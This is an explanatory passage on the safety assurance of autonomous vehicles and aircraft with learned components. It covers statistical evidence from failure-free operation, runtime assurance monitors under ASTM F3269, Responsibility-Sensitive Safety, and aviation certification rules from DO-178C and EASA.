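These calculations assume that the system stays the same, but robotaxi companies regularly change their software. Waymo pools miles from every release because separate comparisons would have less statistical power. Pooling gives a fair estimate of how the service has affected safety so far, but a weaker estimate of how safe the latest release is. If a release drives only 20 million miles before it is replaced, even a record of no deaths rules out only death rates above about 15 per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the human rate used above.

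Ignoring updates when judging software by its failure-free operation can be dangerous, because a fix may fail or introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the software for a long time without any failure arising from the fix seems to be the only way to gain high confidence in it.

In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these failures would not have appeared in its crash statistics. A monitor that checked for this violation could have counted them.

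### New places and shared failures

A low failure rate in one place may not carry over to another. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, regulators said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles on city streets provided little evidence about how its cars would handle these situations.

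Evidence gathered before a change in operating conditions can still have some value afterward. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a car that moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer driving in the same city. If an assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous, the earlier miles reduce the new driving needed. The assessor needs evidence for that belief, which would be much harder to justify if the car moved from city streets to freeways.

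Cars that share software can share failures. Waymo's two November recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). More copies of the same car add mileage but may add few new conditions.

Suppose 100 aircraft use the same controller, which fails in a kind of weather that occurs one day in 1,000 and affects all of them at once. After 300 days, the fleet has flown 30,000 aircraft-days, and there is a 74% chance that the weather has not yet occurred. If it hasn't, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 aircraft-days, although the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The bound is wrong because it treats the 30,000 aircraft-days as independent, when the fleet has only 300 independent observations of this failure.

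### When the monitor miscounts

The bound of 3/n also assumes that the monitor detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the bound after n runs without an alarm is 3/(d × n). With a monitor that detects half of all failures, the same bound therefore requires twice as many runs without an alarm.

The fraction d is hard to know because it depends on the fault. In the water-tank experiments by Giacobbe and colleagues, the best monitor flagged 68% of runs with the more frequent inflow fault and none of the runs with the less frequent one. If d were exactly 0.68, the limit would be 4.4/n. For the less frequent fault, a record without alarms would provide almost no evidence that the fault is rare.

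False alarms also make rare failures hard to measure. A statistical monitor that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run could still raise up to 50,000 false alarms in a million runs. To measure a failure rate of one in a million, somebody would have to find the real failure among them.

Logs should therefore record which kind of mistake a monitor made. Salako and Muhammad describe an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a planned movement. The log contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If it gave only the total of four failures, an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that data without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

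Interventions make failures harder still to count. If the monitor brakes and the car stops safely, nobody observes what would have happened without the braking. Analysts have to reconstruct that outcome from the recorded data, often with a simulation that includes how other drivers might have reacted. The failure count then depends partly on the simulation.

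## How does a monitor that can take over control earn safety credit?

A vehicle with an unreliable controller can still be safe if something trustworthy takes over in time. This design, called runtime assurance, replaces one event that is too rare to test for with several more common ones that engineers can test for separately: the controller makes an error, the monitor misses it, or the recovery function fails. Whether engineers can then multiply the resulting probabilities depends mostly on what the parts have in common.

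### From Simplex to an aviation standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the design to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 and Lui Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. Sha called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". For example, a fast, untrusted program sorts a list, a simple checker tests the result, and a slow but proven program sorts the list again if the result is wrong. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program often makes mistakes.

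A vehicle cannot start again like this, so its monitor has to act while the recovery function can still keep the vehicle safe.

The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for this design, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is written mainly for drones and surrounds the untrusted controller with four trusted parts:

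- An input manager checks sensor data for impossible, outdated or inconsistent values.
- A safety monitor watches the controller's commands, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- A switch passes on commands from exactly one source at any time.
- One or more recovery functions, which receive only checked data, keep the aircraft within its limits.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these parts need the level of assurance that the controller's job would otherwise require. Developers therefore apply the strict development process to simpler software instead of the neural network.

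The untrusted part can even be the pilot. On US Air Force F-16s, an automatic system lets the pilot fly until a crash into the ground is imminent, then takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the recovery as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

### When to switch

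F3269 distinguishes between the limits that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. The recovery function is in control between the threshold and the limits. This gap must be wide enough for the monitor to detect the problem, the switch to act and the recovery to work.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft is rolling at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline, so it drifts sideways at 0.87 m/s. The monitor takes 1 second to detect the error, the switch takes half a second, and the aircraft then brakes evenly to a stop in 3 seconds. It drifts 1.3 m before the brakes act and another 1.3 m while braking. If the runway's edge is 10 m from the centreline, the monitor's trigger threshold can be at most 7.4 m from the centreline.

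If the limit is 1.5 m, no threshold on position alone can work at this heading, because the aircraft drifts 2.6 m, so the monitor must also limit the heading error. At 2 degrees the total drift is 0.52 m, and a threshold just under 1 m is enough. ASTM allows thresholds to change with the situation in this way, and it requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

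The recovery function also limits where the system can operate. ASTM defines the system's coverage as

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of situations in which one recovery function has been shown to keep the aircraft safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor has been shown to detect misbehaviour. If braking is the only recovery function and the evidence for it covers only dry and wet runways, an icy runway is outside the coverage and the system may not be used there, however good the monitor is.

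A cautious estimate of what the recovery function can handle makes the monitor intervene too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by recalculating the recoverable region during operation and choosing among several backup controllers. The system stayed safe under injected faults. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes how to calculate the latest moment at which a switch to recovery is still certain to work. Waiting that long gives the main controller the most freedom but leaves no room for prediction error.

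### The risk of the combination

Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error 10⁻³ times an hour, the monitor misses 10⁻³ of those errors, and the recovery function fails 10⁻⁴ of the times it takes over. An error leads to an accident if the monitor misses it, or if the monitor catches it and the recovery fails:

10⁻³ × [10⁻³ + (1 − 10⁻³) × 10⁻⁴] ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

With the monitor, the accident rate is about one in 900,000 hours, compared with one in 1,000 hours for the controller alone. This is still about 1,100 times the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

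The table applies the zero-failure bound to show how many challenges in a row the monitor or recovery function must handle to support each rate with 95% confidence. The last column shows how long the controller would take to produce that many errors in normal service.

| Assumed rate | Challenges without a failure | Hours of service |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses 1 in 10 | 29 | 29,000 |
| Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3 million |
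| Recovery fails 1 in 10,000 times | about 30,000 | 30 million |
| Monitor misses 1 in a million | about 3 million | 3 billion |

Engineers cannot wait for this many natural errors, so they have to inject faults or use a simulator. That makes the approach attractive. Demonstrating 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ directly would take 2.7 million hours without an accident. Testing the parts takes about 3,000 hours without a controller error, 3,000 challenges to the monitor and 30,000 recoveries. (With 95% confidence in each of the three figures, the guaranteed confidence in the result is only 85%.)

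However, the formula uses the share of the controller's real errors that the monitor misses, and injected errors may be easier to detect than real ones. Suppose the controller and the monitor both use cameras, and low sun blinds both. Three thousand successful tests in good light would not reveal this shared failure. If low sun causes 10% of the controller's errors, the monitor misses at least 10% of them, and the risk rises to about 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 90 times higher. If low sun causes only 1%, the risk is still about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

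### Can a simple monitor justify multiplying?

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, call it well known that two channels cannot be assumed to fail independently. If one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in operation, an assessor can avoid this assumption by multiplying the complex channel's failure probability by the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

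A monitor can earn safety credit even if we assume that an imperfect monitor misses every error. Suppose the controller fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect. An undetected failure then requires both a controller failure and an imperfect monitor, which has a probability of one in a million. Whether the monitor is perfect depends only on its design, so it doesn't change with the light or the weather.

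The assessor's doubts about the two channels can still be related, for example because engineers may have misunderstood a requirement that both channels depend on. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that three estimated numbers are enough for a cautious bound under plausible assumptions. They extend the analysis to monitors that act when they should not, and to monitored designs proposed for aircraft.

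A geofence check might plausibly be perfect, but the betting monitors described earlier need time to collect evidence and will always miss some violations. Their safety credit therefore has to come from a measured miss rate, which is subject to all the problems of shared causes.

That rate can also change when the controller changes. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor, and found that further training could make the controller safer but the monitor less effective, and sometimes the vehicle less safe overall. For example, if training cut the controller's errors from 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour but raised the share that the monitor misses from 0.1% to 1%, the rate of missed errors would double.

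ASTM claims that one benefit of F3269 is that developers can upgrade the controller after certification with few changes to the approval. An upgrade doesn't affect the safety argument if the monitor has been shown to catch every unsafe state in time. But if the monitor's credit rests on a measured miss rate, somebody has to measure that rate again after the upgrade.

Some practitioners object to relying so heavily on the monitor. One told the interviewers in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) that "it should be the combination of the two that makes up safety". ASTM also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller. The formula supports both views, because if a controller makes ten times as many errors and the monitor catches the same share of them, the combination is ten times as dangerous.

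### What unneeded takeovers cost

A monitor could catch every error by never letting the controller act. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes three measures: how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much useful operation is lost. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Combining different types of monitor added almost as much safety as their separate gains added together, but it also lost more useful operation. A monitor that rejects images unlike the training data caused little loss of useful operation on normal images, but it rejected far more images when they were degraded.

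Unneeded takeovers also add risk, because the recovery function can fail during any takeover. If it fails with probability 10⁻⁴ per takeover, f unneeded takeovers per hour add a risk of f × 10⁻⁴ per hour. One unneeded takeover every 100 hours adds 10⁻⁶ per hour, which nearly doubles the total in the example above. A statistical monitor allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm in each one-hour run could add up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, several times all the other risks combined.

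A 5% false-alarm limit may be fine for an audit whose alarms go to an engineer, but it is too high for a monitor that brakes hard. F3269 recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth.

### Checking the positions of other aircraft

Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues designed a monitor for a detect-and-avoid system, which warns of nearby aircraft and suggests ways to avoid them. Their applied study, *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, involved the electric air taxi developer Volocopter, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the CISPA research centre. The detect-and-avoid system gets most of its information from ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft report their own positions. These reports are precise but can be wrong or faked, so the monitor compares them with measurements from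 a second sensor, which locates the other aircraft directly.

Under the industry requirements they use, the two sources must agree on distance to within 0.25 nautical miles (463 m) and on altitude to within 200 feet. The measurements must be no more than 250 milliseconds apart, and the check must be repeated every ten seconds. The requirements also set an error budget of 367 m, which combines six sources of error by adding their squares and taking the square root. This method is appropriate if the errors are independent, but if all six pointed the same way, they would add up to 846 m.

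The design has no separate recovery function. When the monitor cannot validate a position, it restricts the system's output, for instance by blocking warnings or allowing only vertical manoeuvres. The paper treats this as acceptable because the system assists a pilot flying in good visibility. A pilotless air taxi could not rely on a restricted warning system in the same way.

Engineers write the monitor's rules in RTLola, a formal language for checking streams of data. Software works out how much memory the rules need and translates them into program code. Torens and colleagues compared this process with 16 objectives of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Two features help with many of the objectives: a formal rule has only one meaning, and an identifier links each requirement to its rule and code. But they claim no special credit for the monitoring approach or the generated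 code, so reviews and tests still have to verify both.

A formal language can make a rule unambiguous, but it cannot ensure that the rule is the right one, as the paper's own example shows. One requirement is that the bearing error must not exceed a limit, but the printed rule raises an alarm when the error is within the limit. A line of the generated code also applies the arctangent to the wrong quantity. These may be slips in the paper that were never in any aircraft.

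*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) reports on putting RTLola monitors into Volocopter's aircraft. The monitors' rules stayed stable during development, while the hardware and software around them changed often. The main lesson was to keep the rules separate from the code that connects them to each version of the aircraft.

### Looking for people on a landing pad

Torens, Jünger and colleagues at DLR tested a neural network for detecting people on an air taxi's landing pad (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025). A monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the network was designed. These included an altitude of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s and a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical.

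A drone made 12 flights at an airfield, 11 of them over mannequins. Some flights were deliberately too high, too low or too fast, or had a tilted camera. The drone recorded 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled 587 of them, chosen at random. The table compares the network's results on all the labelled images with its results on only those inside the ODD.

| Measure | All images | Inside the ODD |
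|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins detected | 51% | 87% |

The improvement depends on how many flights broke the ODD's limits, so the figures from inside the ODD are more informative. The network still missed 13% of the mannequins there, far above the 10⁻³ in the example calculation. A monitor that checks only whether conditions are within the ODD cannot catch those misses.

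The drone could hover and take many pictures. If errors were independent, the chance of missing the same person in four pictures would be about 0.03%. But four pictures taken within a second are nearly identical, so a person who blends into the concrete in one will probably do so in all of them.

A second monitor looked for images unlike the training data. For one flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and contrast hardly changed, but a measure of the number of edges stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it, so the monitor could easily detect the blur. Because the blur was severe, the test is weak evidence that the monitor would detect a slightly dirty lens. Neither monitor was connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested detection but not the switch or the recovery.

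### Choosing between two neural networks

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann at NASA, combines statistics with formal rules for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A statistical program, SYSAI, runs the aircraft in a flight simulator and builds a model of when it stays safe. Each run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI picks the most informative starting conditions, especially those near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The results supply thresholds for a monitor, R2U2, which checks rules written in temporal logic.

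One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft is near the right side of the runway and keeps pointing further right for more than 10 seconds. The delay avoids alarms about brief deviations, but the aircraft keeps drifting during the delay. At 5 m/s and an angle of 10 degrees, it would drift 8.7 m in 10 seconds. The study uses a safety limit of 40 feet (12.2 m) in one analysis. To raise the alarm before the aircraft passed that limit, the rule would have to start counting within 3.5 m of the centreline, and even this leaves no time for the switch and the recovery.

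The statistical analysis also revealed a problem that a designer might have missed. The network had been trained only on images from 9 a.m., and its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. In response, He and Schumann added a rule that allows operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.

The system has two neural networks and a trusted fallback. The first network performs better overall but fails when there is dirt on certain parts of the lens. The monitor then switches to the second, which is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. This keeps the aircraft moving in more situations, but it departs from the basic design because the second network is also untrusted. The evidence for its safety in those conditions comes from simulator statistics.

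An earlier version of the work shows how much such statistics depend on the chosen limit. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, reports that almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half within 40 feet, and all within 50 feet.

### Planners and checkers in cars

Runtime assurance is still in its infancy in cars, according to He and Schumann. A common form pairs a complex planner, which proposes a path for the next few seconds, with a simpler checker that decides whether the car may follow it. Checking a path is much easier than finding a good one, because the checker only has to confirm that the path stays on the road and avoids anywhere other road users could be.

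The car also needs a fallback for when the checker rejects a path. One solution is for the checker to accept only paths that end in a safe stop. If the next proposal fails the check, the car follows the rest of the last accepted path and stops. This keeps the car safe without a separate recovery controller, as long as its predictions about other road users hold.

A car can pass every short-term check and still make a poor journey overall. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check that a command would still let the car reach its required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

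### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker needs a definition of a safe path. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns principles of careful driving into rules that a program can check. Under RSS, a car must keep a safe distance ahead and to the side, must not insist on its right of way when that would cause a crash, and must take care where its view is blocked.

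The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

The speed of the car behind is v, and the speed of the car in front is w. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at rate c. The car behind accelerates at rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at rate b, the least braking it guarantees. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

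Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The car behind covers 21 m before braking and 60.5 m while braking, and the car in front stops in 25 m, so the required distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the gap falls below this, the car behind must brake at b or harder.

Critics say the result depends heavily on the chosen values. If b is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance falls to 36.3 m. A long gap is safer, but other drivers tend to cut into it, while a short one depends on optimistic assumptions. Supporters reply that the rules at least make these assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can debate them.

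Koopman, Osyk and Weast pointed out in 2019 that slopes, bends and changing grip affect braking, and that cars can collide while braking even if their stopping points are far enough apart. For example, a car braking at 9 m/s² from 30 m/s and a car ahead braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s both need 50 m to stop, so with no response time the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car needs a gap of 10 m to avoid hitting the other before their speeds match. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases. They also proposed dividing the operating conditions into small categories, each with its own values, so that a car on a dry, level road does not have to allow for ice. The proof then holds only if the car correctly detects its current category.

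RSS also assumes that the car knows where everything is. If it measures a 52 m gap as 57 m in the example above, the checker approves a distance that is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate problem and propose redundant sensing systems, which need much less testing if their errors are nearly independent. This calculation again multiplies the error probabilities, so a condition that affects all the sensors, such as heavy snow, could make the real risk much higher than the calculated one.

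## What evidence do aviation authorities ask for?

The more harm a failure could do, the rarer aviation authorities require it to be, and the more carefully engineers must specify, build and check the software involved. In conventional software, engineers can trace every requirement to the code that carries it out. They can't do this with a neural network, so regulators and industry groups are writing separate rules for learned functions. Their drafts assign many tasks to runtime monitors, but so far they exclude learned functions from the most critical roles.

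### Failure targets and assurance levels

The table gives the usual targets for large aeroplanes, as average probabilities per flight hour. Each severity also has a development assurance level, from A to E. The last column shows how many objectives software at that level must meet under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

| Worst effect of the failure | Target per flight hour | Level | Objectives |
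|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft) | below 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous (a few deaths or serious injuries) | below 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major (much smaller safety margins, possible injuries) | below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor (slightly more work for the crew) | below 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | no target | E | 0 |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

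The level depends on what the function is used for. If the taxiing aircraft rolls off the runway at 5 m/s, it might damage its landing gear and injure someone, which would probably count as major and require level C. If the same network steered during take-off, leaving the runway could be catastrophic, and the network would need level A.

Engineers can estimate how often hardware fails from the failure rates of its components. Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain bugs, which are design mistakes that are there from the first day and cause a failure whenever the wrong input arrives. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test long enough to measure such failures at the rates in the table. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains that safety assessments therefore give software no failure rate of its own. The calculation covers the computer that runs the code and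 the data that enter it, and a recognised development process is supposed to make bugs unlikely enough. Level A is a judgement about that process, not a measured rate of one failure per billion hours.

The design of the whole system can lower the assurance level that one part needs. If a catastrophe would require errors in two independent parts, ARP4754B, the industry guidelines for developing aircraft systems, allows one part to be at level A and the other as low as level C, or both to be at level B. Runtime assurance under ASTM F3269 depends on the same idea. The monitor and recovery function must meet the high level, and the learned controller can meet a lower one.

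### A trail from requirement to code

At levels A to C, DO-178C requires developers to trace each piece of code to a detailed requirement, and each detailed requirement to a more general one. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for.

The measure gets stricter from Level C to Level A. Suppose a geofence program has the rule "if the aircraft is near the boundary and heading outwards, turn back". Level C requires the tests to run every statement, which takes one test where the aircraft turns back. Level B also requires each decision to be both true and false during testing, so it takes a second test where the aircraft flies on. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes three tests: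 both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true.

A monitor is also software, so it has to meet the objectives for its own assurance level. The betting monitors need only a few multiplications per reading, which engineers could trace and test without much trouble. But the certificate that such a monitor evaluates is often a neural network, in which case the monitor contains a learned component and falls under the same unfinished rules as the controller.

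### Credit for proofs and for years in service

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. They must write each property they prove in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify every assumption. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property could be false. Where proofs replace tests, measuring which code the tests ran is no longer very informative, so developers must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. They must still run tests on the real computer, because a proof about a program may not cover how the hardware executes it.

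The proof by Katz and colleagues that the taxiing aircraft stays on the runway uses a trained image generator in place of a real camera on a real runway. Justifying that assumption would be the hardest part of getting the proof accepted. Statistical monitoring cannot earn credit as a formal method because its results are not sound in the sense of DO-333. A test with a 5% false-alarm limit may reject a valid certificate, and a run without an alarm may contain a violation.

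DO-178C also lets applicants propose service history as evidence, if the authority agrees in advance. This is mostly useful for older software that has flown for years but lacks some of the documents the standard requires. The applicant has to show that the software stayed under version control, that it flew in conditions similar to the new ones, and that it flew long enough. Any changes made during that period need their own analysis. The applicant must also show that people noticed and reported problems, since a record without errors is weak evidence if the operator never looked for them.

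A monitor could help meet that last condition, because it records errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Even so, the credit applies to particular objectives and does not establish a failure rate for the software. The standard contains no guidance on models that predict software reliability, because its writers did not consider the predictions trustworthy enough.

### Why a neural network does not fit

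A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing an aviation standard for machine learning. Its presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a gap between existing standards and neural networks. Existing standards assume that people design software from requirements, that other people can understand the design, and that the code traces back to the function's purpose. In a neural network, training produces the detailed design from data. People cannot read that design directly, and no individual weight traces to a requirement.

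Developers could technically satisfy DO-178C without learning much about how the network behaves. The code that runs a network is mostly a short set of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single runway image executes nearly all of it. One test would therefore bring code coverage close to 100%, but the network could still fail on the next image. Goodloe pointed out that counting activated neurons instead is not much better.

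EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny from code to data. Developers must show that their data are correct and representative of the intended conditions, that the trained model performs well on data not used in training, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the trained model. EASA set out objectives for this in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which it dates to March 2024. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, so it is the best available indication of what applicants would have to provide.

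Issue 2 of EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them. An automatic taxiing system is at Level 2A if a pilot can check and override every decision it makes, and at Level 3B if nobody is involved in the operation. Issue 2 does not cover Level 3B. These levels describe how much authority people keep, and they are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

### A probability for the network after all

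Objective SA-01 requires a safety assessment that accounts for the peculiarities of machine learning. One of its conditions is that, because experience is limited, EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain nothing at level A or B. EASA also rules out lowering the level of items inside a learned component. The wording is less clear about whether an independent monitor outside the component could lower the level that the whole component needs, as F3269 designs are meant to allow.

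Where the assessment needs numbers, EASA expects a cautious estimate of how often the learned component will fail, which nobody expects of conventional software. Developers measure the component's error rate on the data they used to develop it, estimate how much worse it could be on new data, and add a safety margin. They then analyse how the surrounding software changes the probability of a dangerous output.

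The surrounding software must prevent most of the network's errors from causing failures. Suppose a camera network could be badly wrong on 0.8% of images and processes ten images a second. It could then produce about 288 bad estimates an hour, whereas the target for a major failure is fewer than one per 100,000 hours. If a filter ensured that only five bad estimates in a row caused a failure, and if errors were independent, failures would occur about once in 850,000 hours. But errors tend to occur on consecutive images, as in the landing-pad example. EASA raises the same concern about redundant components and asks developers to check that their errors are uncorrelated.

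EASA also warns that these error estimates are averages. Like conformal guarantees, they can hide poor performance in rare conditions, such as worn runway paint. As one remedy, EASA suggests finding the regions where errors cluster and restricting operation there. It concedes in a footnote that connecting probabilities in machine learning with safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research.

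### Monitoring the operating conditions

An error estimate is valid only under the conditions in which developers obtained it, so EASA wants the aircraft to detect when those conditions no longer hold. EASA distinguishes between the operational domain, which applies to the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD), which applies to the learned component. Suppose an automatic taxiing system is approved for all daytime operation, but its camera network is unreliable in low sun. When the sun is low, the aircraft is outside the network's ODD but still within the system's operational domain, so something else, such as satellite navigation, has to keep it on the centreline. When night falls, the whole system is outside its operational domain and must alert the crew, who follow a procedure for ending the operation safely.

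Four objectives deal with the monitors themselves:

- EXP-05 requires a check that the inputs stay within the ODD, in both their range and their distribution.
- EXP-06 requires a check that the outputs stay within the expected performance limits.
- EXP-07 requires a check that confidence in the outputs stays high enough. (EXP-04 requires the system to produce a measure of confidence.)
- EXP-08 requires the system to record the results of these checks.

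Checking whether a quantity such as altitude or camera angle is within range is simple, as in the landing-pad tests at DLR. EASA acknowledges that the check is much harder for images and suggests using a separate program to recognise inputs unlike the training data.

A distribution is a property of many inputs, so it can change even when every input is within range. For example, wet runways might make up 5% of the training images but 30% of the images in service. Detecting such a change is a statistical problem, and a betting monitor suits it because it can check after every image while keeping false alarms under control. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* describes a test of this kind of change in the X-Plane flight simulator.

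Monitoring the network's performance is harder because it requires an independent source for the right answer. If satellite navigation is accurate enough for that, it is reasonable to ask why the aircraft needs the network. One possible answer is that the independent source can detect an error of several metres but is not precise enough to steer by. The monitor would then catch large errors but miss small ones, which the safety assessment would have to account for.

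EASA accepts either actual measurements or an estimate of uncertainty as a basis for confidence. Conformal prediction could supply an error margin, but that margin might be too small outside the operational design domain (ODD), which is a good reason to check the inputs as well.

### Recording what happened

Objective EXP-09 requires enough recorded data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does. The data must let an analyst identify each departure from expected behaviour, with its time and severity, reconstruct the inputs and outputs around it, and follow long-term trends. Accident investigators also need to reconstruct how the system and the crew interacted, so the aircraft must carry memory that survives a crash.

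Analysts could use these recordings to find the monitor's mistakes as well as the network's. An onboard monitor must produce a result within a fraction of a second, but an analyst on the ground can take hours, use data from other sources and know how the flight ended. Checking a random sample of flights without alarms this way would give an estimate of how many failures the monitor misses. EASA does not ask for such a sample in these objectives, but a long record with no alarms is hard to interpret without one.

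### Checking the design assumptions in service

Objective SA-02 requires applicants to decide which data they need for a continuous safety assessment. EASA wants this assessment to detect incidents and slow declines in performance before the safety margin is gone, and to confirm that the design assumptions, including those about the ODD, still hold. Objective SA-03 requires applicants to set the measures, targets, alarm thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. A related provision, ORG-03, requires a company process for analysing the data and resolving the problems.

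A monitor that audits certificates would fit naturally here. EASA mentions neither certificates nor betting tests here, so an applicant would have to propose them and explain how an alarm relates to a hazard. That would be hard to explain for a system like the pushed oscillator of Cao and colleagues.

The evaluation period affects which statistics are valid. If a manufacturer runs an ordinary significance test every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the months are independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could instead use a stricter monthly threshold, or a betting test that keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%.

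For aircraft, EASA suggests building on the mandatory maintenance checks that look for hidden faults at fixed intervals. A gradual change in the network's inputs would then be treated much like a worn part that gives no sign of trouble until another part fails. EASA also proposes updating the original safety assessment with data from service, as Denney and Pai did in their taxiing example. If the data reveal an unsafe condition, existing rules lead to an airworthiness directive, a legal order to fix the aircraft.

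### A monitor as a safety net

EASA accepts that developers may not be able to explain a network fully or meet every learning-assurance objective. Objective SRM-01 requires them to decide whether the remaining risk needs an extra layer of protection, and if it does, SRM-02 requires them to provide one. The main option is a monitor that watches the learned component's output, disables the component when necessary and hands over to a traditional backup. Another is to let the crew switch the function off.

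The more critical the function and the more authority it takes from people, the greater the need for this safety layer. Relevant service experience also counts, so a good record could support a less extensive layer.

EASA accepts that a safety net can cover gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not a missing safety, security or ethics assessment. The safety assessment must also examine the safety net itself, including whether it is independent enough of the network. This is stricter than the basic idea of runtime assurance, in which developers can treat the controller as completely untrusted. Under EASA's approach, an applicant with an excellent monitor must still do as much learning assurance as is practical.

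Developers must provide some of the evidence again when the aircraft changes. If they move an unchanged network to a different onboard computer, they can keep the credit for its training, but EXP-04 to EXP-09 apply again. A faster or slower computer may change when the monitor receives its readings. The calculations for the taxiing aircraft showed that a half-second delay can determine whether a recovery works.

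### From concept paper to regulation

EASA is turning this guidance into rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. According to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task builds on Issue 2 and has four parts: a general framework that responds to the EU's AI Act, accepted ways to comply with that framework, rule changes for the areas of aviation that the Act names, and rule changes for other areas such as aerodromes. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, including those for aircraft design, drones and air taxis.

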